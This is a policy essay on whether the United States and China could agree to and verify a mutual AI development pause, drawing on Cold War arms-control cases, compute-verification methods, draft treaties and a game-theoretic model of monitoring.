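On 12 December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow negotiations at the same time (Burr 2009, *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*). The 572 planned missiles were a response to Soviet weapons aimed at Europe, above all the SS-20. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s, a proposal known as the "zero option". Moscow feared the American missiles but was reluctant to give up its own, which were already in place, according to *Milestones*, a State Department history.

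Moscow wanted a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. Soviet negotiators walked out on 23 November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive. There were no talks on these missiles in 1984, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, but in January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to start again.

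Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader two months later. At first he tied any deal on medium-range missiles to limits on long-range ones and on Reagan's planned missile defences. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, reconsidered this on 26 February 1987, in a discussion included in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Gorbachev complained that the talks were reaching a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister during the walkout, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted this would be "a step backwards".

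The Soviet Union then dropped the linkage and also agreed to destroy a newer missile, the SS-23, according to a summary on the History News Network. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

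The INF Treaty backed up satellite monitoring with five kinds of on-site inspection. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that Soviet negotiators made most of the proposals for even more intrusive checks, despite their government's reputation for secrecy. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019) describes how American and Soviet team leaders signed a joint report in May 1991 after the last of 654 SS-20 missiles was destroyed.

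The treaty kept these missiles out of both arsenals for more than two decades. In July 2014 the United States first accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States withdrew in 2019.

### What changed Moscow's mind

Gorbachev partly credited the American missiles for the agreement. In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), he said Soviet leaders had concluded that deploying their own missiles was a mistake, because it had allowed the United States to put Pershing IIs within five minutes' flight of Moscow, which he compared to "holding a gun to our head". His account supports those who think pressure produces agreements, but Soviet negotiators had earlier walked out of talks over the same missiles. The National Security Archive notes that some in Moscow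 saw NATO's 1979 decision as the "last drop", after which they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan.

The new leadership must therefore be part of the explanation, though historians disagree about what influenced it. An essay on the History News Network argues that the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons influenced Gorbachev, and quotes him as saying that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar groups. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth give more weight to economic pressure, arguing that changes in global production influenced Soviet foreign policy much more than scholars had thought. Both accounts could be right. A struggling economy gives a government a reason to spend less on weapons, but doesn't necessarily lead it to sign a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into missile bases.

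Parity explains the INF Treaty less well than it explains the ABM Treaty. In 1981 the Soviet Union already had its SS-20s, while the American missiles hadn't arrived, so Moscow wasn't waiting to catch up. Better terms don't explain it either, because Moscow eventually accepted a broader version of the offer it had rejected. According to NTI, the talks began with a focus on Europe and ended in a worldwide ban that also covered shorter-range missiles. The Soviet government dropped its refusal because it had changed its view of its own interests.

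Chris McGuire's plan for China resembles the American strategy in the INF case. A wider American lead in AI would put pressure on Beijing, as the Pershing missiles did on Moscow. However, he wants to keep chip controls out of the talks, whereas in 1987 Washington gave up the missiles.

Another reason China might not follow the Soviet example is that, according to McGuire, its military strategists believe arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) gives this view some support. It argues that in the talks that led to the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons, Washington used the language of stability to get cuts in the Soviet missiles it feared most, while leaving its own high-technology weapons relatively free. The Soviet Union had wanted equal limits on advanced offensive and defensive weapons. A Chinese negotiator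 who has studied START might therefore scrutinize any American definition of a "dangerous" AI model.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would manage atomic energy, inspect every country and punish violations, and no country could veto the punishments. According to EBSCO, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would begin to destroy them once the system was fully working.

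Gromyko, then the Soviet representative, answered five days later. He proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946). An American archival paper published by ICAAD says the stocks were to be destroyed within three months of ratification.

The two plans had similar aims, but each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and abandon its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would know how to build more. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviets weren't secretly building their own.

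On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the UN from adopting it.

Stalin's papers give some idea of how firm the refusal was. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add an offer of international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed within two days. The offer was weak evidence that he would compromise, because in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to deny Washington any political benefit from its nuclear monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding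 alternative helped him do that.

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up America's bombs. If Gromyko was right, Stalin's refusal was firm.

But Washington didn't test him with a better offer. Time reported that Baruch treated the slightest suggested change to his plan as an outrage. The American plants kept producing bomb material at full speed throughout the talks, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of those plants. The Soviets later complained that when they finally offered inspection, the majority decided that wasn't enough without international ownership of raw materials. They also said the proposed authority would really be a trust run by the United States through its voting majority, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of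 New Zealand. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also treated countries with and without the bomb differently. China and the other four recognised nuclear powers could keep their weapons, while every other member had to promise never to build any and to accept inspections. China got this status although it had taken no part in the negotiations. India had lost a border war with China in 1962. It had not tested a device, so it would have had to join as a country without weapons.

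Indian diplomats called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) discriminatory, but one leading diplomat was privately unconvinced by some of his own arguments. In a top-secret note of 11 April 1968, Ambassador M.A. Husain wrote that India's demand for the treaty to also stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons was "purely tactical" (*Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*). He advised against proposing amendments, since that might imply India would sign if other countries accepted them. He also warned against saying too much about the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers might respond with better security guarantees and take away India's reason for refusing.

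The government's draft instructions followed nine days later. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told the delegation to vote for changes that would strengthen the treaty's link with disarmament, then explain that these did not go far enough. "It is safe to predict that they will not," he added. Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, concludes from these papers that India had decided not to sign before the final draft reached the UN. On 12 June the General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was one of 21 countries that abstained.

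This is probably the closest thing to a firm refusal in the archives, but India's position was less cynical than Husain's note makes it sound. P.N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, wrote at length about the dangers of the arms race and denied that India was simply keeping its options open. A year earlier, India had sent an envoy to ask the nuclear powers for security guarantees, so its position may have hardened as the talks went on. Even Husain wanted officials to study how the treaty could be improved in case India had to sign one day. In a separate study, Kumar says nobody has conclusively explained the decision.

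India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. In *India and the NPT*, Weiss (2010) describes a dual strategy of building weapons while criticising the treaty and campaigning for disarmament. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to nuclear trade with India even though it remained outside the treaty.

Lock-in alone doesn't explain India's refusal, because most countries without nuclear weapons accepted the same unequal terms, some of them reluctantly. Australia's prime minister wanted to keep the option of a bomb and Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Australia still ratified it in 1973, and Brazil joined in 1998. India had a hostile nuclear neighbour and a good chance of building its own bomb, so it had more to lose than most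 countries by accepting those terms.

### Biological weapons after 1972

The Soviet Union readily signed the Biological Weapons Convention when it opened in April 1972. The convention banned developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin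 acknowledged it in 1992.

This case is the best historical support for the third premise of Bessent's argument, that China would cheat on an agreement and nobody would find out in time. A great power signed a treaty, broke it on a huge scale and hid the details for most of twenty years. Western governments were suspicious after Sverdlovsk but couldn't prove enough to stop it.

The Soviet Union was still running its biological weapons programme in 1988, when its officers began escorting American inspectors around missile bases under the INF Treaty. It was keeping that treaty while breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, so its general trustworthiness can't explain the difference. An SS-20 missile was large, had no civilian use and came from known factories. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and its staff can destroy the evidence before an inspector arrives. Inspections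 might therefore have caught less than they did with missiles. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention anyway, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### The cases side by side

| Proposal | Main stated objection | What changed | Time to signature | How parties could check | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on missile defence, 1967 | Offensive weapons and Vietnam mattered more | Near-parity; doubts about defences; linked limits on offensive missiles | About 5 years | Satellites | One admitted Soviet violation; US left in 2002 |
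| Zero option, 1981 | Moscow would scrap existing missiles in return for planned ones | American missiles arrived; Gorbachev took power | 6 years | Satellites and on-site inspection | 2,692 missiles destroyed; US alleged Russian cheating and left in 2019 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Inspection came before American disarmament; no veto | The Soviet Union built a bomb | Never signed | International authority | Arms race |
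| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Unequal duties | Not enough to persuade India | India never signed | Inspection of members without nuclear weapons | India tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | – | Signed when it opened | No inspection system | Secret Soviet programme until at least 1992 |

This table can't be used to estimate how likely a reluctant state is to sign a treaty. Historians have written so much about the ABM and INF treaties because governments signed them, and an unbiased sample would also include many proposals that one side dismissed and everyone soon forgot. Most weapons never became the subject of a serious treaty. Nobody negotiated a limit on machine guns, and no treaty bans cyberweapons. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare.

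The cases aren't independent either. Four of the five involve the Soviet Union, and Gromyko was involved in at least three of them. A government with different leaders or a different history might have behaved differently under the same pressure.

### How an AI pause would differ

The INF Treaty covered weapons that both sides had built and understood, but an AI pause would restrict future systems whose exact capabilities nobody knows. A pause would also cost companies revenue, whereas the ABM and INF treaties covered weapons that only governments bought.

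Both have partial precedents. The Montreal Protocol, which Gan mentions, phased out commercially valuable chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though scientists had good evidence of the harm and companies could develop substitutes. The ABM Treaty banned some systems that neither country had yet built, including space-based missile defences. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration became interested in such weapons. Burr quotes Reagan as saying that a narrow reading of the treaty could "set us back", and Reagan's lawyers produced a more permissive one. A government may find it easy to give up a technology that seems remote, then regret the promise once the technology looks useful.

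India's case shows how civilian benefits complicate a ban. India wanted the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for purposes such as engineering, but Husain privately admitted that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was scientifically untenable. AI has far larger and more obvious civilian benefits, so a government would have a much better argument for exempting "peaceful" training runs, and it could use that exemption to develop military capabilities.

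The speed of AI development is another difference. Almost five years passed between the Glassboro summit and the ABM Treaty. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months, which would mean about fifteen doublings over the same period. Negotiators working at that pace might finish long after the systems they hoped to prevent were in use. But Gan argues that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Both conditions would apply to a pause between the two leading AI powers.

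### Lessons that survive the differences

Whatever the technology, the reasons a government gives for refusing are often a poor guide to what it will sign. Officials said what suited them at the time, whether they were undecided like Kosygin, determined like Stalin or improvising like Husain. A promise that meets a government's stated objection may not change its answer, and the government may drop a stated condition when its interests change.

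India's instructions suggest checking whether a government proposes terms of its own. A government that wants better terms has a reason to propose them, while one that has already decided to refuse has a reason to support other countries' improvements but propose none itself, in case they are accepted. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly set out terms for an AI pause. This is consistent with a firm refusal by either of them, but also with their not yet having thought seriously about a pause.

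The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also suggest that a capable state finds it much harder to accept an offer that leaves it permanently without something its rival has. China is in a better position on AI than the Soviet Union was on nuclear weapons in 1946 or India was in 1968. It already has advanced models, and neither it nor the United States is known to have superintelligence. A pause now would preserve an American lead, but it wouldn't let some countries keep superintelligence while barring others from it. If one country built superintelligence first and then proposed a ban, its rival would face something much closer to the Baruch Plan. This gives advocates of a mutual pause a reason to make the offer early.

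An analyst in Beijing could find plenty of evidence in these cases that Americans are unreliable partners. The United States withdrew from both the ABM and INF treaties, and Baruch barely negotiated. But she would also have to consider that the United States destroyed its own missiles under the INF Treaty and let Soviet inspectors watch. She might also notice that American leaders may have made an offer in 1970 hoping for a refusal. If Washington offered China a pause for the same reason, Beijing could show that the offer was insincere by accepting it, and Washington would then have to decide whether it was willing to pause.

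## Whether a promise to pause could be checked and kept

If either government accepted the other's offer of a mutual pause, each would have to check whether the other had stopped. The third premise of Bessent's argument is that China would cheat and nobody would notice in time. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a great power can cheat on a treaty without being noticed in time when the treaty has no inspectors. An AI pause could have inspectors, but a government that sincerely wanted a pause might still refuse to let them in.

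### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating isn't enough to explain why states so rarely limit their weapons. They reason that a state that intends to comply can prove it by opening its territory to the other side, so if it refuses, something about giving that access must worry it.

Their explanation is that inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learn things that would help an attacker. For a deal to work, inspectors must therefore be likely enough to catch cheating that neither side gains by it, but they must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

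Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspections deter cheating only if they have at least a 40% chance of catching it, but that inspections thorough enough to have more than a 60% chance would leave the inspected state dangerously exposed. Both sides could accept any level of inspection between the two. If deterrence required a 70% chance instead, no level would work, and the two states would keep arming even though both would gain from a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

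The trade-off is harsher when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors then have to visit more places and look more closely. It is also harsher when other secrets are in the same buildings.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly from assumptions, that the programmes were continuing, and the United States invaded in 2003.

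Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required, because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it did not trust Germany. Coe and Vaynman argue that the limits on battleships worked better because spies could check them without anyone's permission.

An AI data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to find than a weapons laboratory. But the chips that train a new model can also run an old one for customers, and an inspector outside the building can't tell which they are doing. The building may also hold military work, customers' data and the weights of valuable models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

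Both governments would have reason to worry about what inspections might reveal. China is the more secretive state, so inspections could expose more about its armed forces and government. American companies have better models, so they could lose more to theft.

A training pause would at least avoid the most sensitive inspections, because inspectors could concentrate on data centres and would not have to examine drones or missiles. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects the worst political obstacles when governments try to regulate AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

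### What inspectors could check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many claims that governments might want to verify, including what safety tests a company has run and how people use its finished models. Verifying a pause is a narrower task because it mainly requires knowing whether anyone is training a more capable model.

The table lists the main ways to check whether a promise to pause is being kept. Its judgements of how ready each method is largely follow *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often replace the missing technology.

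| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | New chips that disappear between factory and data centre | Chips that someone hid before counting began | Feasible for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Data-centre declarations and inspections | Undeclared chips at a known site, or chips that leave it | Secret sites, and military sites that inspectors can't enter | Yes, if governments allow visits |
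| Training records | A banned training run on declared chips | False entries that nobody tests | Partly; full checks need a computer both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Yes |
| Intelligence | Large purchases, heavy power use, hidden construction | Small or well-disguised sites | Yes, but its reach is uncertain |

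Inspectors would start by counting advanced AI chips at the factories, since very few plants make them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks new chips would be much easier to track than those already sold. Inspectors could then visit data centres, compare the chips there with the owners' declarations, and install cameras to make sure none left. Chips could also transmit their location, but a cheat who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake the signal.

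Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could repeat some of the jobs to see whether the results matched. The site would pass if the chip hours that the records didn't explain were too few for a banned training run. But inspectors would need somewhere to repeat the jobs without either side stealing the other's secrets.

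A cruder method would reveal less. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a customer's question in text requires very little. Engineers could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with each other but limit how much data the group could exchange with the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a training run spread over many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

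As a last resort, a country could switch its chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they are off. This would reveal almost nothing about the country's models, but it would stop the country from using the models.

People are harder to hide than computer code. *Article IX*, a commentary on a proposed treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, cites an Amazon research chief who would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous budget to build a frontier model. If several of them vanished into a secret project, their colleagues might notice. But whistleblowers would probably expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating, because a Chinese engineer would take a much bigger risk by reporting a secret state project to foreigners. Barnett warns that interviews with researchers will matter less once AI systems can do the research.

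He thinks governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because the model's owner could never prove that every copy was gone. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

### Two proposed agreements

Researchers have tried to turn these methods into complete agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for an immediate halt. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called Plan A, which allows years of supervised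 progress before a pause.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When the pause starts | When the agreement takes effect | 2035, six years after the two countries make a deal |
| Most capable AI allowed | Existing models, plus new ones below a low training limit | About the level of top human experts |
| How long it lasts | Until development is safe, perhaps decades | Until 2040 |
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, monitored above 10²² | Only in audited data centres |
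| Research | Bans on work that advances general AI | Open to outside scrutiny |
| Chips | Any group more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored site | Inspectors count chips and audit data centres |
| Who is in charge | A council led by the United States and China | Each country regulates its own companies, and others check |

The operations in MIRI's limits are the individual calculations a computer performs in training. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ of them, so one small hidden cluster wouldn't be much use. A hundred such clusters would need a week if they could work together perfectly. Ordinary connections between sites are too slow for that, but researchers are getting better at training models across several locations.

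Smuggled chips are a larger problem. Just 1% of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 could complete a run of that size in under two days. That wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since DeepSeek used about four times as many operations to train its R1 model. MIRI's researchers set the limit low partly because better methods reduce the computation needed, which they estimate falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the limit could produce a model that would once have taken 27 times as much computation. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips.

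*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% of the world's stock in January 2026 would be about 225,000 H100-equivalents. The plan's authors argue that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed them. This argument is less persuasive after 2035, because a secret project could catch up with open projects that had stopped.

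The authors estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. They expect the technology to take one or two years to develop. These are advocates' estimates, but even if the true costs were several times higher, they would be small beside what American companies spend on AI. Political permission to inspect would probably be harder to get than the money.

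*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic's post, objects that Plan A explains how to make computing visible but has no real procedure for making decisions. If inspectors found 2,000 chips missing, someone would have to decide whether this was a clerical error or a secret project, and the two governments might disagree.

Chinese engineers who object to being frozen in second place would probably prefer Plan A, since it would give them until 2035 to catch up. American companies might find it harder to accept, because they would have to reveal more of their research while still ahead. But MIRI's researchers admit that the agreement they propose would also give up the American lead and could expose secrets.

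### How likely cheats must be to get caught

Gan's model suggests that inspections might be enough to deter cheating on a pause even if they were far from certain to catch it.

In Gan's payoffs, a side gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught in time. If its rival finds out in time and restarts, the two are racing again and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and it has a higher expected payoff than keeping to the pause only if the chance of being caught in time is below about 32%.

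Whether the rival finds out in time depends on the response window, which in Gan's example is 12 months at the start of the pause. Monitoring intensity, *m*, is the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a continuing violation. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* times *w* is 0.383. Gan treats 0.383 as a measure of the temptation to cheat. The monitoring needed for deterrence is this temptation divided by the response window:

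*m* ≥ 0.383 / 12 ≈ 0.032 discoveries per month.

At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to discover a violation.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring each country will accept. Before accounting for monitoring, a pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan assumes that each unit of *m* reduces this advantage by 27, so neither country will agree to more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 discoveries per month. The required monitoring reaches this limit when the response window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence outweighs the benefit of the pause.

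At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. In Gan's model, the risk of punishment deters cheating, much as the risk of a fine deters train passengers from travelling without a ticket even though inspectors never check most of them. But a government that valued victory more than Gan assumes, or expected a milder punishment, might still cheat.

Many leaders would find a 68% chance of failure unacceptable even if they thought an attempt to cheat was unlikely. In Gan's example, inspectors would catch only about 49% of violations in time, even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for. To keep a cheat's chance of success down to 10%, they would need about 0.19 discoveries per month at the start, roughly three and a half times as many as either country would pay for. Monitoring would have to become about 71% cheaper before they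 would pay for that many.

In this example, inspectors would probably fail to catch any one attempt to cheat in time, but China would still have no reason to cheat. Bessent's third premise therefore needs evidence that inspectors might miss cheating and evidence about how much China would expect to gain from it.

### A response window that shrinks

Even if neither country trains a better model during the pause, companies keep adding chips to serve their customers. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating later would have more chips, so it would catch up with the paused leader sooner.

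| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24 of a planned 36. Gan puts the last worthwhile date at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain possible through month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a country that started cheating could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries wouldn't agree to the pause at all.

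Slow decisions would also make the last date earlier. If the honest country took a month to restart after discovering a violation, the date would move from month 18.9 to 14.8. With a two-month delay, it would be 10.9. A government that waited for a full diplomatic investigation could use up much of the time its inspectors had gained.

The window is shorter if the follower depends less on the leader's ideas. A country six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader and didn't need to borrow ideas. A pause would never be possible at Gan's original monitoring cost, but one could start if that cost fell by half.

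This makes it hard to choose when to negotiate. If China's lag were smaller, Beijing would have less fear of lock-in and might be more willing to sign, but the agreement would be harder to police. If the two countries were equal and a secret six-month lead were decisive, Gan's original level of spending could never deter cheating. If a decisive lead took twelve months instead, cooperation would last through month 12.4.

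Negotiators could make cooperation last longer by restricting new data centres as well as training, though customers would then have to share fewer chips. Gan suggests requiring both countries to do the same safety research during the pause and checking that they do. This would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and in one illustration it extends cooperation to month 25.5. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or a much greater benefit from cooperation than Gan's main example assumes.

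### Assumptions behind the dates

The monitoring cost, like Gan's payoffs, is illustrative, and the model assumes that both countries prefer a pause to a race, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Its conclusion that growing compute shortens the response window is more reliable than any of its dates.

In the model, inspectors' findings are always true and both governments accept them. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and a country caught cheating would deny it, which could lead to disputes like the one over China's alleged nuclear test.

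The honest country must also be willing to restart. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The American response to Russia's alleged INF violation took five years, and a response that slow would be useless in Gan's example. Restarting a training programme should be quicker than answering a new missile, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would restart.

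That threat could be weaker if racing is very dangerous. In Gan's scenario with an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader is reluctant to restart for the first 6.1 months. Safety research then makes a restart less dangerous, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is only 28%, the pause is worth so little that the countries would pay for adequate monitoring only through month 0.1.

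Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes its paused models. Yet in the simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only that final level mattered, the follower's secret advance wouldn't be decisive. Gan also fixes the window for detecting an American breakout at 12 months. If the window shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4, because China would no longer have enough time to catch the United States.

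The model includes the money and staff that monitoring requires but leaves out the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn secrets. In Gan's example, each country is initially 0.64 better off in a pause than in a race, after paying for monitoring. If the secrets inspectors would learn were worth more than that to a country, it would refuse the pause. By month 12, that advantage has fallen to 0.30. A method that reveals little, such as narrow connections between groups of chips, might therefore be better than a more accurate one that gives inspectors access to everything.

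### What America would have to promise

Even if Chinese inspectors counted American chips, Beijing could still worry that the United States might use its existing lead against China or leave the agreement when that suited it.

To ease the first worry, Patell and Guest consider promises that would be damaging to break, as well as what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. Possible measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how American AI models behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities.

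These measures would themselves be hard to verify. Chinese experts would want to confirm that the US military was using the model with the rules in it, and the Pentagon would be reluctant to let them check. Patell and Guest accept that reassuring China would be hard if it were certain that America was about to gain overwhelming power. But China may doubt that such power is possible or that America would use it, and it may expect to catch up eventually. In that case, an imperfect American promise might be enough. A mutual pause would also help, because neither country would be training the systems that might provide such power.

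Beijing has more reason to worry about an American withdrawal. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties, and in 2020 it also withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory (HCSS, a Dutch think tank, 2024). A Senate-approved agreement would carry more weight than a president's word, but Wolfsthal (2020) reported that some analysts saw no future for arms treaties that need Senate approval. Russia isn't a reliable partner either. It suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

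Chinese officials could also suspect that Washington wanted inspections mainly to gather intelligence. War on the Rocks argues that American leaders have often favoured arms control when they thought it would give them an advantage. It cites President Eisenhower's original proposal for mutual surveillance flights. The Americans stood to learn a great deal from the flights, while the Soviet Union depended on hiding its weakness. If Moscow refused, Washington could claim a propaganda victory.

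An open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating because the other country can resume development the same day. The two would then be racing again, though perhaps on different terms. The treaty commentary in *Article VI*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, warns about a country that joins, builds up its chip industry during the pause, and then leaves. It recommends tighter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because a factory can keep making chips for years.

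Plan A would discourage withdrawal by placing each country's newest computers where the other could reach them. If either country left in order to race, it would risk losing the machines it needed to win. This would protect Beijing much better than an American promise. But a president who agreed to it would have to defend the decision to members of Congress, such as John Moolenaar, who want to protect America's lead.

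## How to test a claim about China's intentions

Members of Congress weighing an agreement with Beijing would hear confident claims about China from officials, companies, campaigners and Chinese state media. Few of them could inspect a data centre or read party documents in Chinese. They could still put five questions to anyone who claimed to know what China would do:

1. Whom in China do you mean?
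2. What kind of pause do you mean, on what terms and by when?
3. Do you have access to relevant evidence?
4. Would your evidence look different if you were wrong?
5. What would change your mind?

The order matters because evidence can't support or undermine a claim until the speaker has said who it is about and what that party would refuse, and many claims fail at this step.

Victor Gao told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", NDTV Profit reported. Gao is the vice-president of a Chinese think tank and can't commit the government, and his reported remarks don't mention a pause, so an American who quoted them as proof that China won't pause would be claiming too much. Taken literally, the quote is an argument for a mutual pause, which would make it harder for any country to dominate. But Gao added that China's refusal to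 allow dominance was why it was so committed to AI leadership, and that commitment is harder to reconcile with stopping.

A claim also needs a date. China will almost certainly not agree to a pause at the Miami summit in December 2026, but the claim that it won't agree before 2030 is much bolder. China refused a nuclear test ban in the 1960s but signed one in 1996.

Speakers have different kinds of evidence. A negotiator may know what Chinese officials have said in private, while an AI company may see who is copying its models. Neither necessarily knows what Xi would accept. A speaker who can't reveal secret evidence can at least say what kind it is, such as a private refusal of a specific offer.

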